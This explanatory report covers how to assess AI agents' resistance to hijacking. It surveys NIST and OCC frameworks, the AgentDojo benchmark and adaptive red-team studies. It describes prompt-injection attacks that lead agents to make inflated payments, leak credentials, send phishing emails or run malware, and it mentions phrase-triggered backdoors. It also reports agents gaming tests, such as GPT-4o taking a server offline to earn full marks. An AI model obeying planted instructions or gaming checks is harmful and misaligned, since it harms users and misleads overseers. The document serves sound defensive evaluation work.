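*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general list of outcomes that a well-protected organisation achieves, to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January, and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The preliminary draft's three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it consists mainly of tables that add considerations for AI to each outcome and propose a priority from 1 to 3.

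These priorities would help a small company decide what to review first. They don't include a way for an assessor to establish that the company has achieved an outcome, so she would still need methods like those in SP 800-53A. The draft isn't binding, but regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for diligence, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

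A control overlay would be closer to a checklist, because it selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST released a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including one for a single agent and one for systems of several agents. ExecutiveGov describes one of the agent cases, an office assistant that creates calendar entries and handles other routine work. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence". Only the overlay for predictive AI has even an annotated outline, which NIST released in January 2026.

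For now, whoever reviews the invoice agent has to choose and adapt the controls herself. Besides least privilege, she would probably include logging, incident response and control over changes to the agent's instructions. Another assessor might leave one of these out and reach a more favourable verdict on the same agent. Assessors could differ even more over a system of several agents. If the company added a second agent to approve the first one's payments, an assessor would have to decide whether to check that the first agent can't use the second's authority.

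### Permissions for unpredictable work

Least privilege is much harder to review if nobody can list in advance what an agent needs to do. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with companies.

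The invoice agent's job is narrow enough for the assessor to list the permissions it needs and compare them with those it has. She cannot make such a list for an office assistant that may book a flight one day and draft a contract the next. She could check the logs and question any permissions the assistant has not used, but one that has gone unused for six months may be essential for the annual accounts. The company could instead grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorisation policies can change with an agent's circumstances like this. The assessor would then have to review the rule that grants access, because the permissions themselves would change from hour to hour.

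An agent can also reveal sensitive information by combining records that are harmless separately. Each manager at the company might be allowed to see her own department's invoices, but an agent that summarised all of them could reveal a product the company hasn't announced. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. Ordinary access reviews check records one at a time, so they would probably miss this problem.

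The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that by November 2026 the centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking feedback on a rolling basis. The centre plans to eventually publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The first phase covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the company if its suppliers began sending agents to query their invoices.

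The paper's areas of interest make a reasonable list of evidence for an assessor to request, although the paper sets no requirements for her. She could ask for proof of the agent's own identity, the name of the person whose authority it uses, a log that nobody can alter without detection, and a record of where the data behind each action came from. That record would be especially useful after a hijacking, because she could use it to trace the instruction back to the invoice that carried it.

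The critical infrastructure project is at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced on 7 April that NIST would develop a profile of the AI RMF for operators of essential services. Their examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own within tested guardrails, and AI systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors. They also plan to address fail-safe operation and the need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. The profile would help operators communicate such requirements to developers and suppliers. An assessor could then compare each written requirement with the supplier's evidence. This could be particularly helpful for assessing resilience, which a review of access permissions barely covers.

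### How a bank regulator approaches review

On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI. It is aimed mostly at generative systems and agents, and has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under resilience, examiners consider whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from an agent's failure while its critical business carries on. The assurance group covers evidence that the controls continue to work.

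If a bank ran the invoice agent, an examiner might first ask what the agent is for and which actions the bank permits, then what happens if it gets one wrong. The OCC ranks uses by their consequences, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's illustrative four-tier scale, in which Tier 1, the most critical, is for systems with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances.

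The invoice agent would probably be in Tier 1, since it pays suppliers without asking anyone. The bank could reduce its autonomy by having a clerk approve every payment over $500. But Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, so examiners have to judge whether the clerk's approval is enough. They also look at whether the people overseeing an agent have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. A clerk who has to approve 300 payments in a morning may have the authority to stop one but lack the information and practical ability to do so.

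According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that checking a system at a single point in time may be insufficient when its outputs vary or when model updates, prompts or third-party modifications change its behaviour. Such changes affect some findings much more than others. If the developer replaces the model in June, the bank's payment cap still works as it did in March, but the agent may no longer stop and ask when a supplier's bank details change, because that behaviour depended on the old model. An assessor who marks which findings depend on the model can tell the bank which checks to repeat after an update.

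The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. Examiners may still refer to it during inspections, so many banks will presumably prepare answers.

### What respondents told CAISI

CAISI's request for information in January 2026 drew more than 80 substantive comments on how to assess agents, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest from the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). Over half of the respondents it lists are companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others are trade associations, think tanks, university researchers and California's privacy regulator. The list omits at least two organisations that published their responses, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Computing Research Association (CRA).

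In NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. They saw a role for government in offering implementation guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

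This agreement is a weak guide to how secure agents are, because the respondents chose to take part and many have a commercial interest. Okta, for example, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". It may be right, but it sells identity services, so its opinion is not independent evidence. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that if NIST adopts one firm's approach to agent identity, everyone else has to make their systems work with it and that firm gains a lasting advantage.

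The rules of the request also discouraged respondents from submitting the most useful evidence. NIST (2026) said it would post comments without redaction and told respondents to leave out confidential business information. A company whose agent had leaked customer records would therefore have had a strong reason not to mention it.

Respondents differed over how firm the guidance should be and which designs it should favour. Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies' resources in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that making the guidance voluntary would limit its force much, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt NIST's standards as their own test of reasonable care. Cognition, which makes a coding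 agent, argued for isolating agents from the rest of a computer with virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of separation in which programs share the core of the host's operating system.

### Whether existing controls are enough

Wallsten and Oh Lam find that the most common position is to extend existing frameworks, and they count Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among its supporters. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) gives part of the reasoning, which is that secure inputs, monitoring and access control were concerns in software long before agents. NIST likewise observed, in a post about weak identity practices for agents, that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. The post drew on comments on the identity concept paper.

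The review of the invoice agent supports this view to some extent. The agent's worst faults were a copied set of permissions and a setting that nobody switched off, and an auditor with no knowledge of language models could have found both. Adaptation is also practical because organisations already employ people who know how to assess these controls. NIST seems to have chosen adaptation, since its *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes "expanding and customizing" its existing frameworks to cover agents.

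Those who want more than the older controls emphasise what those controls miss. CNAS itself adds that agents bring distinct and novel challenges. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that adversaries can now place backdoors in the agents themselves. A phrase in outside material could trigger such a backdoor, which is a risk for federal agencies because they process enormous numbers of public submissions and contractor documents. An auditor could examine every permission of a backdoored agent and find nothing wrong. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes the field as "still nascent" and agents as hard to evaluate, which is a reason to doubt that assessors can simply reuse their existing methods.

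According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft said that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's later guidance on uninstructed actions partly fills this gap with a new definition, so at least in this case, adapting the existing ones wasn't enough.

CRA (2026) takes a position between these two. It asks NIST to build on the AI RMF and the Playbook and turn "human in the loop" into specific practices that an assessor can test. For coding agents, these would include named roles, such as a code owner and a security reviewer, and points at which a person must approve what the agent has written. An assessor could then check whether a named reviewer approved each of last month's changes, which would tell her much more than a general policy requiring human oversight.

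The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to adapt the older controls for agents, and hardly anyone appears to want NIST to start again. Those controls transfer well where they limit what an agent can access or record what it did, but badly where they assume that an authorised action is a wanted one, because a hijacked agent can take authorised actions that its user doesn't want. New requirements seem most justified where that assumption fails. For example, a rule could require a payment to match the original order as well as go to an approved supplier.

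### The model or the whole system

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and other respondents argued for at least one deterministic safeguard outside the model. The bank's payment cap is an example, because it applies the same limit whatever the model has read. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and similar attacks most of the time. On this view, an assessor should concentrate on what the system allows and not count the model's refusal to misbehave as a control. Boston Consulting Group described the change as a move from what a model can generate to what a system is permitted to execute.

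There is a good case for assessing the model too. No permission check can distinguish a correct payment to an approved supplier from an inflated one. Unless the company checks payments against orders or requires human approval, only the model's judgement can stop an inflated payment. Anthropic includes models that "surface uncertainty and pause before high-impact actions" among its own measures, together with approval steps and tool permissions that users can configure. A company that relies on the model to pause needs to know how often it does. The developer is also better placed than its customers to look for a backdoor, and its findings could help everyone who uses the model.

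Testing the model alone would still miss a lot. For example, a user could install a malicious add-on that compromises an agent whose model had passed every test. In its warning about backdoors, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies gives the example of ClawHub, a marketplace for these add-ons, which are called skills.

Since MEASURE 2.7 applies to the whole system, the company can record the developer's tests only as evidence about one component, the model. The assessor should note the model's version, the date, and the tools and instructions the developer used. A model that ignored planted instructions when it could only search the web may behave differently once it can read and pay invoices, so the company would need to repeat the test on its own agent.

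## Benchmarks that use a fixed set of attacks

A company that wants to test its own agent can start with a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks and attacks with automatic scoring. The simplest benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, written in advance, so every agent faces the same ones whatever its defences. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released AgentDojo, one of the leading benchmarks for agent hijacking.

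### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a team chat on Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each contains invented data and tools that read and change it, with about 70 tools across the four. Because the tools change the data, the state of the simulated bank after a test shows which payments the agent made.

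A test in the bank might go like this:

1. The agent receives a legitimate task from its user, such as paying a bill saved in a file.
2. The software selects an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and plants an instruction to that effect in material the agent will read. To choose the place, it uses a stored list of the tool calls that solve the user's task.
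3. The agent works on the task until it finishes or gives up.
4. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Some other benchmarks use a language model to score the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model that scores it.

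AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The office environment has 40 user tasks and six attacker goals, giving 240 cases. The first version had 629 cases across all environments, from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. AgentDojo reports the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. It also reports utility under attack, which counts a user's task as complete only if the agent caused no harmful side effects. An agent that pays the user's bill but also pays the attacker therefore fails the task.

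The simulated attacker can write text only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an incoming email or on a web page, and can't change the model or the operator's instructions. The attacker may know the user's name and which model the agent runs on, but gets only one attempt at each case, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out.

### The 2024 results

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with a planted message whose wording had worked well in early trials. The results for six of them were:

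| Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

These models are long out of date, but their scores still show how much a result depends on the test. Debenedetti and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4o, and each succeeded in only about 4% to 6% of cases. If the benchmark had included only those three, GPT-4o would have looked fairly secure. When they counted a case as a success if any of the four wordings worked, the rate rose to about 58%. A message that addressed the agent by the wrong model name worked about half as often, so an evaluator who reuses old attacks without updating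 such details may overestimate the agent's security.

The average also hides large differences between workplaces. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workplace, possibly because outsiders control much of what the agent reads there. A company whose agent mostly reads web pages would therefore learn more from the Slack result than from the average of 47.7%.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow. The margin for GPT-4o's utility without attack is ±3.6 percentage points, which is about right for 629 independent tests. But there are only 97 user tasks, so a margin of about nine points would be more appropriate. The attack success rate has a similar problem, because the 629 cases share 27 attacker goals and one attack wording.

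### Newer models and wider benchmarks

It's uncertain how well AgentDojo separates the best models of 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo workplaces and found that their behaviour varied substantially, so the benchmark can probably still separate models in a mixed group. But the differences between the best models may be disappearing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes models as "increasingly robust to known static attacks" and calls this a key challenge for benchmarking. If attacks almost never succeed against several models, the benchmark can't rank them.

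AgentDojo has also changed since 2024, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. CAISI published its own extended version in January 2025, with new goals that included running an untrusted program on the user's computer, stealing files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent it tested carried them out frequently. An assessor who quotes an AgentDojo score should therefore give the version, the attack and the model.

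WASP tests web agents, RedTeamCUA and OS-Harm test agents that operate a computer, and Agent Security Bench covers many types of attack. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses it to test a model that screens an agent's actions. An agent could do well on many hijacking tests by ignoring every instruction it finds in its data, but that would often make it useless in real work. For example, an invoice agent has to follow a supplier's legitimate request to quote a reference number with the payment. AgentDyn can show whether a defence distinguishes helpful instructions from malicious ones or blocks them all.

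*StepGuard* also uses AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent refuses when the user openly asks it to do something harmful, such as commit fraud. AgentHarm results are poor evidence about hijacking, because an agent that refuses every such request might still follow a planted instruction to do something that looks harmless, like forwarding a document.

### CAISI's comparisons of models

CAISI has used hijacking tests to compare models from different developers. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious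 instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials.

NIST's summary gives this ratio without the rates behind it. Rates of 12% and 1% would produce a ratio of 12, and so would 60% and 5%, but a company might accept a 1% rate and reject a 5% one. Press reports give some rates for DeepSeek's other two models, R1 and V3.1. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests and the leading US model in none, so there is no finite ratio. Neither result is for R1-0528, the model behind the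 figure of 12, but they suggest that the gap varies a lot with the model and the attacker's goal.

A ratio is also unstable when the lower rate is small. If the 37% and the 4% each came from 100 independent tests, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 3 to 25. The models would still clearly differ, but the size of the difference would be uncertain.

The number of breaches a company suffers also depends on who attacks it, what its agent is allowed to do and how quickly staff notice, so the ratio doesn't mean that a company would suffer 12 times as many with DeepSeek. Doing better doesn't make the US models safe either, because a 4% rate is high if an attacker can send a hundred emails.

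CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in NIST's announcement the commerce secretary says the evaluation shows that "American AI dominates". This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the rates and test settings before relying on the headline.

The comparison in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was more favourable to a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it on HijackEval, a private benchmark with simulated email, calendar and documents. HijackEval had four attacker's tasks and three places to plant an instruction. For each model and each combination of task and place, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and measured its success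 rate on a separate set. This is stricter than giving every model the same wording, because each model faces the known attack that works best on it.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. But CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks on one of the tasks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed US models. The public attacks alone could not have shown that GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than a US model that they also never hijacked.

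The two groups of models also ran with different protection. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus with their developers' system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added safeguards, because a company that hosts such a model itself gets none. This comparison is fair for a customer who would use each model as supplied, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves. A company could add its own filter to GLM-5.2 and might close part of the gap. The protection used in the 2025 comparison is less clear. Ticong writes that all the models ran on local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers haven't released the weights.

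A government evaluation of a model may not include a hijacking test. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April for capability and cost only, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on how well that model can carry out cyber tasks. A model that is good at attacking computers can still be easy to hijack, so an assessor shouldn't cite either evaluation as evidence that an agent built on the model is secure.

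### Why a good score can mislead

The most serious weakness of fixed attacks is that developers can train models to resist them. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but that new attacks written for it succeeded far more often than the older ones. Training on published attacks isn't cheating, and it improves the model, but the score is then a poor measure of how well the model resists attacks it wasn't trained on.

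Tests of capability have a similar problem, because benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data. CAISI distinguishes this from "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer during the test. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 did. Contamination from training is probably the greater worry for hijacking tests, because an agent can ignore a planted message without looking anything up.

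It is hard to say how much contamination inflates hijacking scores, but results on capability benchmarks suggest that it may inflate scores there. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which aren't public, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. It was five percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on a public software test and 16 behind on a private one. The private test may separate models better, so the wider gap doesn't prove that V4 Pro had seen the public questions.

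Scoring can also be wrong. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's original cases, so earlier scores may be somewhat too high or too low. Even a scoring program that works as intended may check for too little or too much. One attacker goal in the travel workplace requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so its attack success rate for that goal was 0%. An agent that leaked the details but booked nothing would count as secure. HijackEval partly avoids this problem by also recording whether the agent completed part of the attacker's task.

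The opposite error occurs when a program credits a result without checking how the agent produced it. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, agents had to use a particular flaw to produce some effect on a server. GPT-4o instead took one server offline by overwhelming it with data, and the program gave it full marks. The same error could occur in a hijacking test. If the user had asked the agent to email a file to the same address the attacker wanted it sent to, a program that checked only for the email would record a hijacking that never happened. The sensible precaution is to read a sample of the full records, including some scored as safe.

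A model can appear secure because it is weak. Command R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate among the six models in the table, but it also completed the fewest tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the planted message has misled them. If so, attacks on a company's agent could succeed more often after the company replaces a weak model with a more capable one, even if the new model is no easier to mislead. Capability doesn't explain all the differences between models, though. When not under attack, Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o, yet attackers succeeded against it less than a quarter as often.

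AgentDojo can separate an agent's ability to carry out an attack from how easily it is misled by giving it the attacker's goal openly, as if its user had asked for it. Suppose an agent makes a particular transfer in 20% of cases when the request is open and in 10% when it comes from a planted message. The attack worked about half as often as the agent's ability allowed, so the low 10% rate partly reflects the agent's limited ability. If a better model could make the transfer every time and was just as easy to mislead, the attack success rate would be about 50%.

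Finally, the simulated workplaces are much simpler than real ones. The first version of AgentDojo contained only 136 kilobytes of data, and no user task needed more than 18 tool calls. The mix of tasks can also make a defence look better than it would be elsewhere. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside material. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only involved reading data, while the attacker's goal involved changing or sending something. The defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which happened in 17% of cases. That share would be far higher for an invoice agent, because nearly every task ends in a payment.

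The first version also left out attacks that develop over time. Each case has a single user task, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent that reads a planted message during one task will act on it when it later gets a suitable one. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The cases also don't test whether a hijacked agent can mislead a second agent that trusts it, or whether false information saved in an agent's memory affects its later work. A company whose agent has a memory or works with other agents can't treat a good AgentDojo score as covering those risks. If it has no other test for them, it should list them under MEASURE 1.1 as risks it hasn't measured.

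### What fixed tests do well

Fixed tests are still useful, mainly because they are cheap and repeatable. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running all 629 attack cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and that the 97 user tasks without attacks cost another $4. At that price, a company can repeat the whole test each time it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools.

Fixed attacks are better than changing ones for comparing repeated tests. Suppose 3 of 200 attempts against the invoice agent succeed before a model update and 14 of 200 succeed afterwards. Because the attacks are identical, the company has good reason to suspect the update, and it can examine the attempts that newly succeeded, of which there are at least 11, to see what they have in common. If the testers had also improved their attacks, the company couldn't tell whether the increase came from the update or from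 the better attacks.

Fixed attacks are also useful for a first comparison of defences, but doing best in that comparison doesn't prove that a defence is secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after each tool call was a reasonable defence against their attack, but doubted that it would work against an attacker who knew about it. Testers can rule out a defence with little effort if it fails even against the fixed attack.

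If an old, public attack often succeeds, the agent is plainly vulnerable, because anyone can copy that attack. If the attack always fails, the agent has met a minimum standard, but its resistance to new attacks is still unknown. A company could reasonably refuse to deploy any agent that fails the fixed test and require further testing of any that passes.

A company can also build its own version, since AgentDojo lets users add tools, tasks and attacks. The company could simulate its order database and its bank, including the payment limit, and write cases around its own invoices. These tests would cover the whole system, in line with MEASURE 2.7, and no model developer would have trained on them. They would take more work than running the standard cases because someone has to write each task and its scoring program by hand.

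### Keeping the test data secret

NIST is trying to deal with contamination by keeping test data private. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring, and runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics data and video events as the first three subjects. NIST explains that all three involve analysing images. None concerns agents, so AITE currently provides no evidence about how secure they are. NIST plans to add tasks over time, which could eventually include hijacking.

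If NIST added hijacking, keeping the test data hidden would reduce the advantage that developers get from training on known attacks, provided the attacks were secret as well as the tasks. HijackEval is private, but its 31 fixed attacks came from public sources, so a developer could have trained a model to resist them without seeing the benchmark.

The attacks would be harder to keep secret when testing some models than others. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers under its own control, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Testing through a cloud service sends the planted messages outside the tester's systems, and the developer may be able to see them. NIST would need either a copy of the model to run itself or an agreement that the developer won't keep or train on the test material. It would also have to limit how often a developer can submit a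 model, because developers can learn a little about the hidden attacks from each new score.

Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to check. CAISI could find and fix AgentDojo's bugs because the code was public. NIST could get some of the benefits of both hidden and public tests by regularly replacing its attacks and publishing each retired set. Researchers could then look for faults in the scoring, and companies could add the old attacks to their regression tests.

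Even a secret set of attacks would be fixed during the test. It could show how an agent handles attacks its developer hasn't seen, but a real attacker may watch what the agent does and rewrite the message after each failed attempt.

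## Red teams that adapt their attacks to the agent

In an adaptive test, people or software play the attacker, watch how the agent and its defences respond, and revise their attacks. This comes closer than a fixed test to what a determined criminal could do. The results are harder to interpret, though, because they depend on who attacked and how long they kept trying.

### How an adaptive test works

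The testers begin with a threat model. For the invoice agent, they might assume a dishonest supplier who can send invoices, knows that an agent reads them and wants to be paid $19,000 for a $1,900 order. They also decide how much he can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who know everything about a model, including its internal values, attackers who see how likely the model considers each possible output, and attackers who see only the output. The supplier would see less than any of them, since he only learns whether the money arrives. Testers often assume a better-informed attacker anyway, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once somebody learns how it works.

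The testers then send a first batch of planted instructions and record whether each one failed because the model ignored it, the filter caught it, or the bank refused the payment. They rewrite the attacks that came closest and send them again. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the approach. A person can do this by trial and error, or a language model can do it automatically and write hundreds of variations.

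The testers stop when they reach a limit they set in advance, such as 100 attempts for each of the attacker's goals. If they stopped whenever the agent began to seem secure, the result would depend partly on their patience. They should also try the finished attacks on invoices they didn't use during development.

If the testers move on to the next goal after each success, the success rate per attempt isn't very informative. The share of goals reached at several points in the budget is more useful. Suppose they reach 2 of 20 goals on the first attempt, 7 within ten attempts and 12 within 100. The rates of 10%, 35% and 60% show how quickly success increases with more attempts. With only 20 goals, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 39% to 78%.

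### Why a result needs its budget

Measured attack success rates vary widely for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 0.5% per attempt in a public competition. A company that saw only the 0.5% figure might buy the model for a job that it would rule out after seeing the 63% figure.

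The higher figures can't be calculated from the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt, because the attempts aren't independent. If they were, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. Testers therefore have to run all 100 attempts to measure the success rate.

The meaning of "attempt" varies too. In the competition, people could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per try and 12.8% per submission.

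The number of attempts also doesn't measure the attacker's ability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, researchers gave different attacking models the same stored strategies and up to 150 attempts against an agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The more capable attacking models found better ways past its defences. The researchers believe that skill at hijacking correlates with skill at other kinds of cyberattack. If so, a result from a fixed number of attempts will go out of date as attacking models improve, even if the company never changes its agent.

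### The hijacking study of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, measured what happens when testers tailor their attacks to a model. Its test agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which was then among the best models on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking. The model is long obsolete, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

The institute added three kinds of attacker goal to AgentDojo: data theft, phishing and running an untrusted program. The last is especially serious because an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can then launch an ordinary cyberattack from it.

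Red teamers from the institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured success on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81% against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

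Picking the strongest of several new attacks may have raised the 81% a little, and the institute didn't report how many attempts or hours the red team needed, so we don't know how much effort that success rate took. The comparison still shows that 11% badly understated the agent's vulnerability, because a successful attack proves that the agent is open to it, however long it took to find.

In a separate experiment, the institute tested five attacker goals, running each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The testers repeated the attacks without rewriting them, so the increase came from variation in the agent's responses. Some cases evidently resisted the attack nearly every time, and a company would want to identify them.

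The average also hid differences between the goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. Attacks that ran a malicious script often succeeded and had serious consequences, so a company with these results should probably address them first.

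### Two public competitions

A few red teamers can miss attacks that a crowd would find. Gray Swan has therefore run prize competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised agents in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe a later one that covered only indirect prompt injection.

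| | Agent competition, spring 2025 | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% overall; 0.5% to 8.5% by model |

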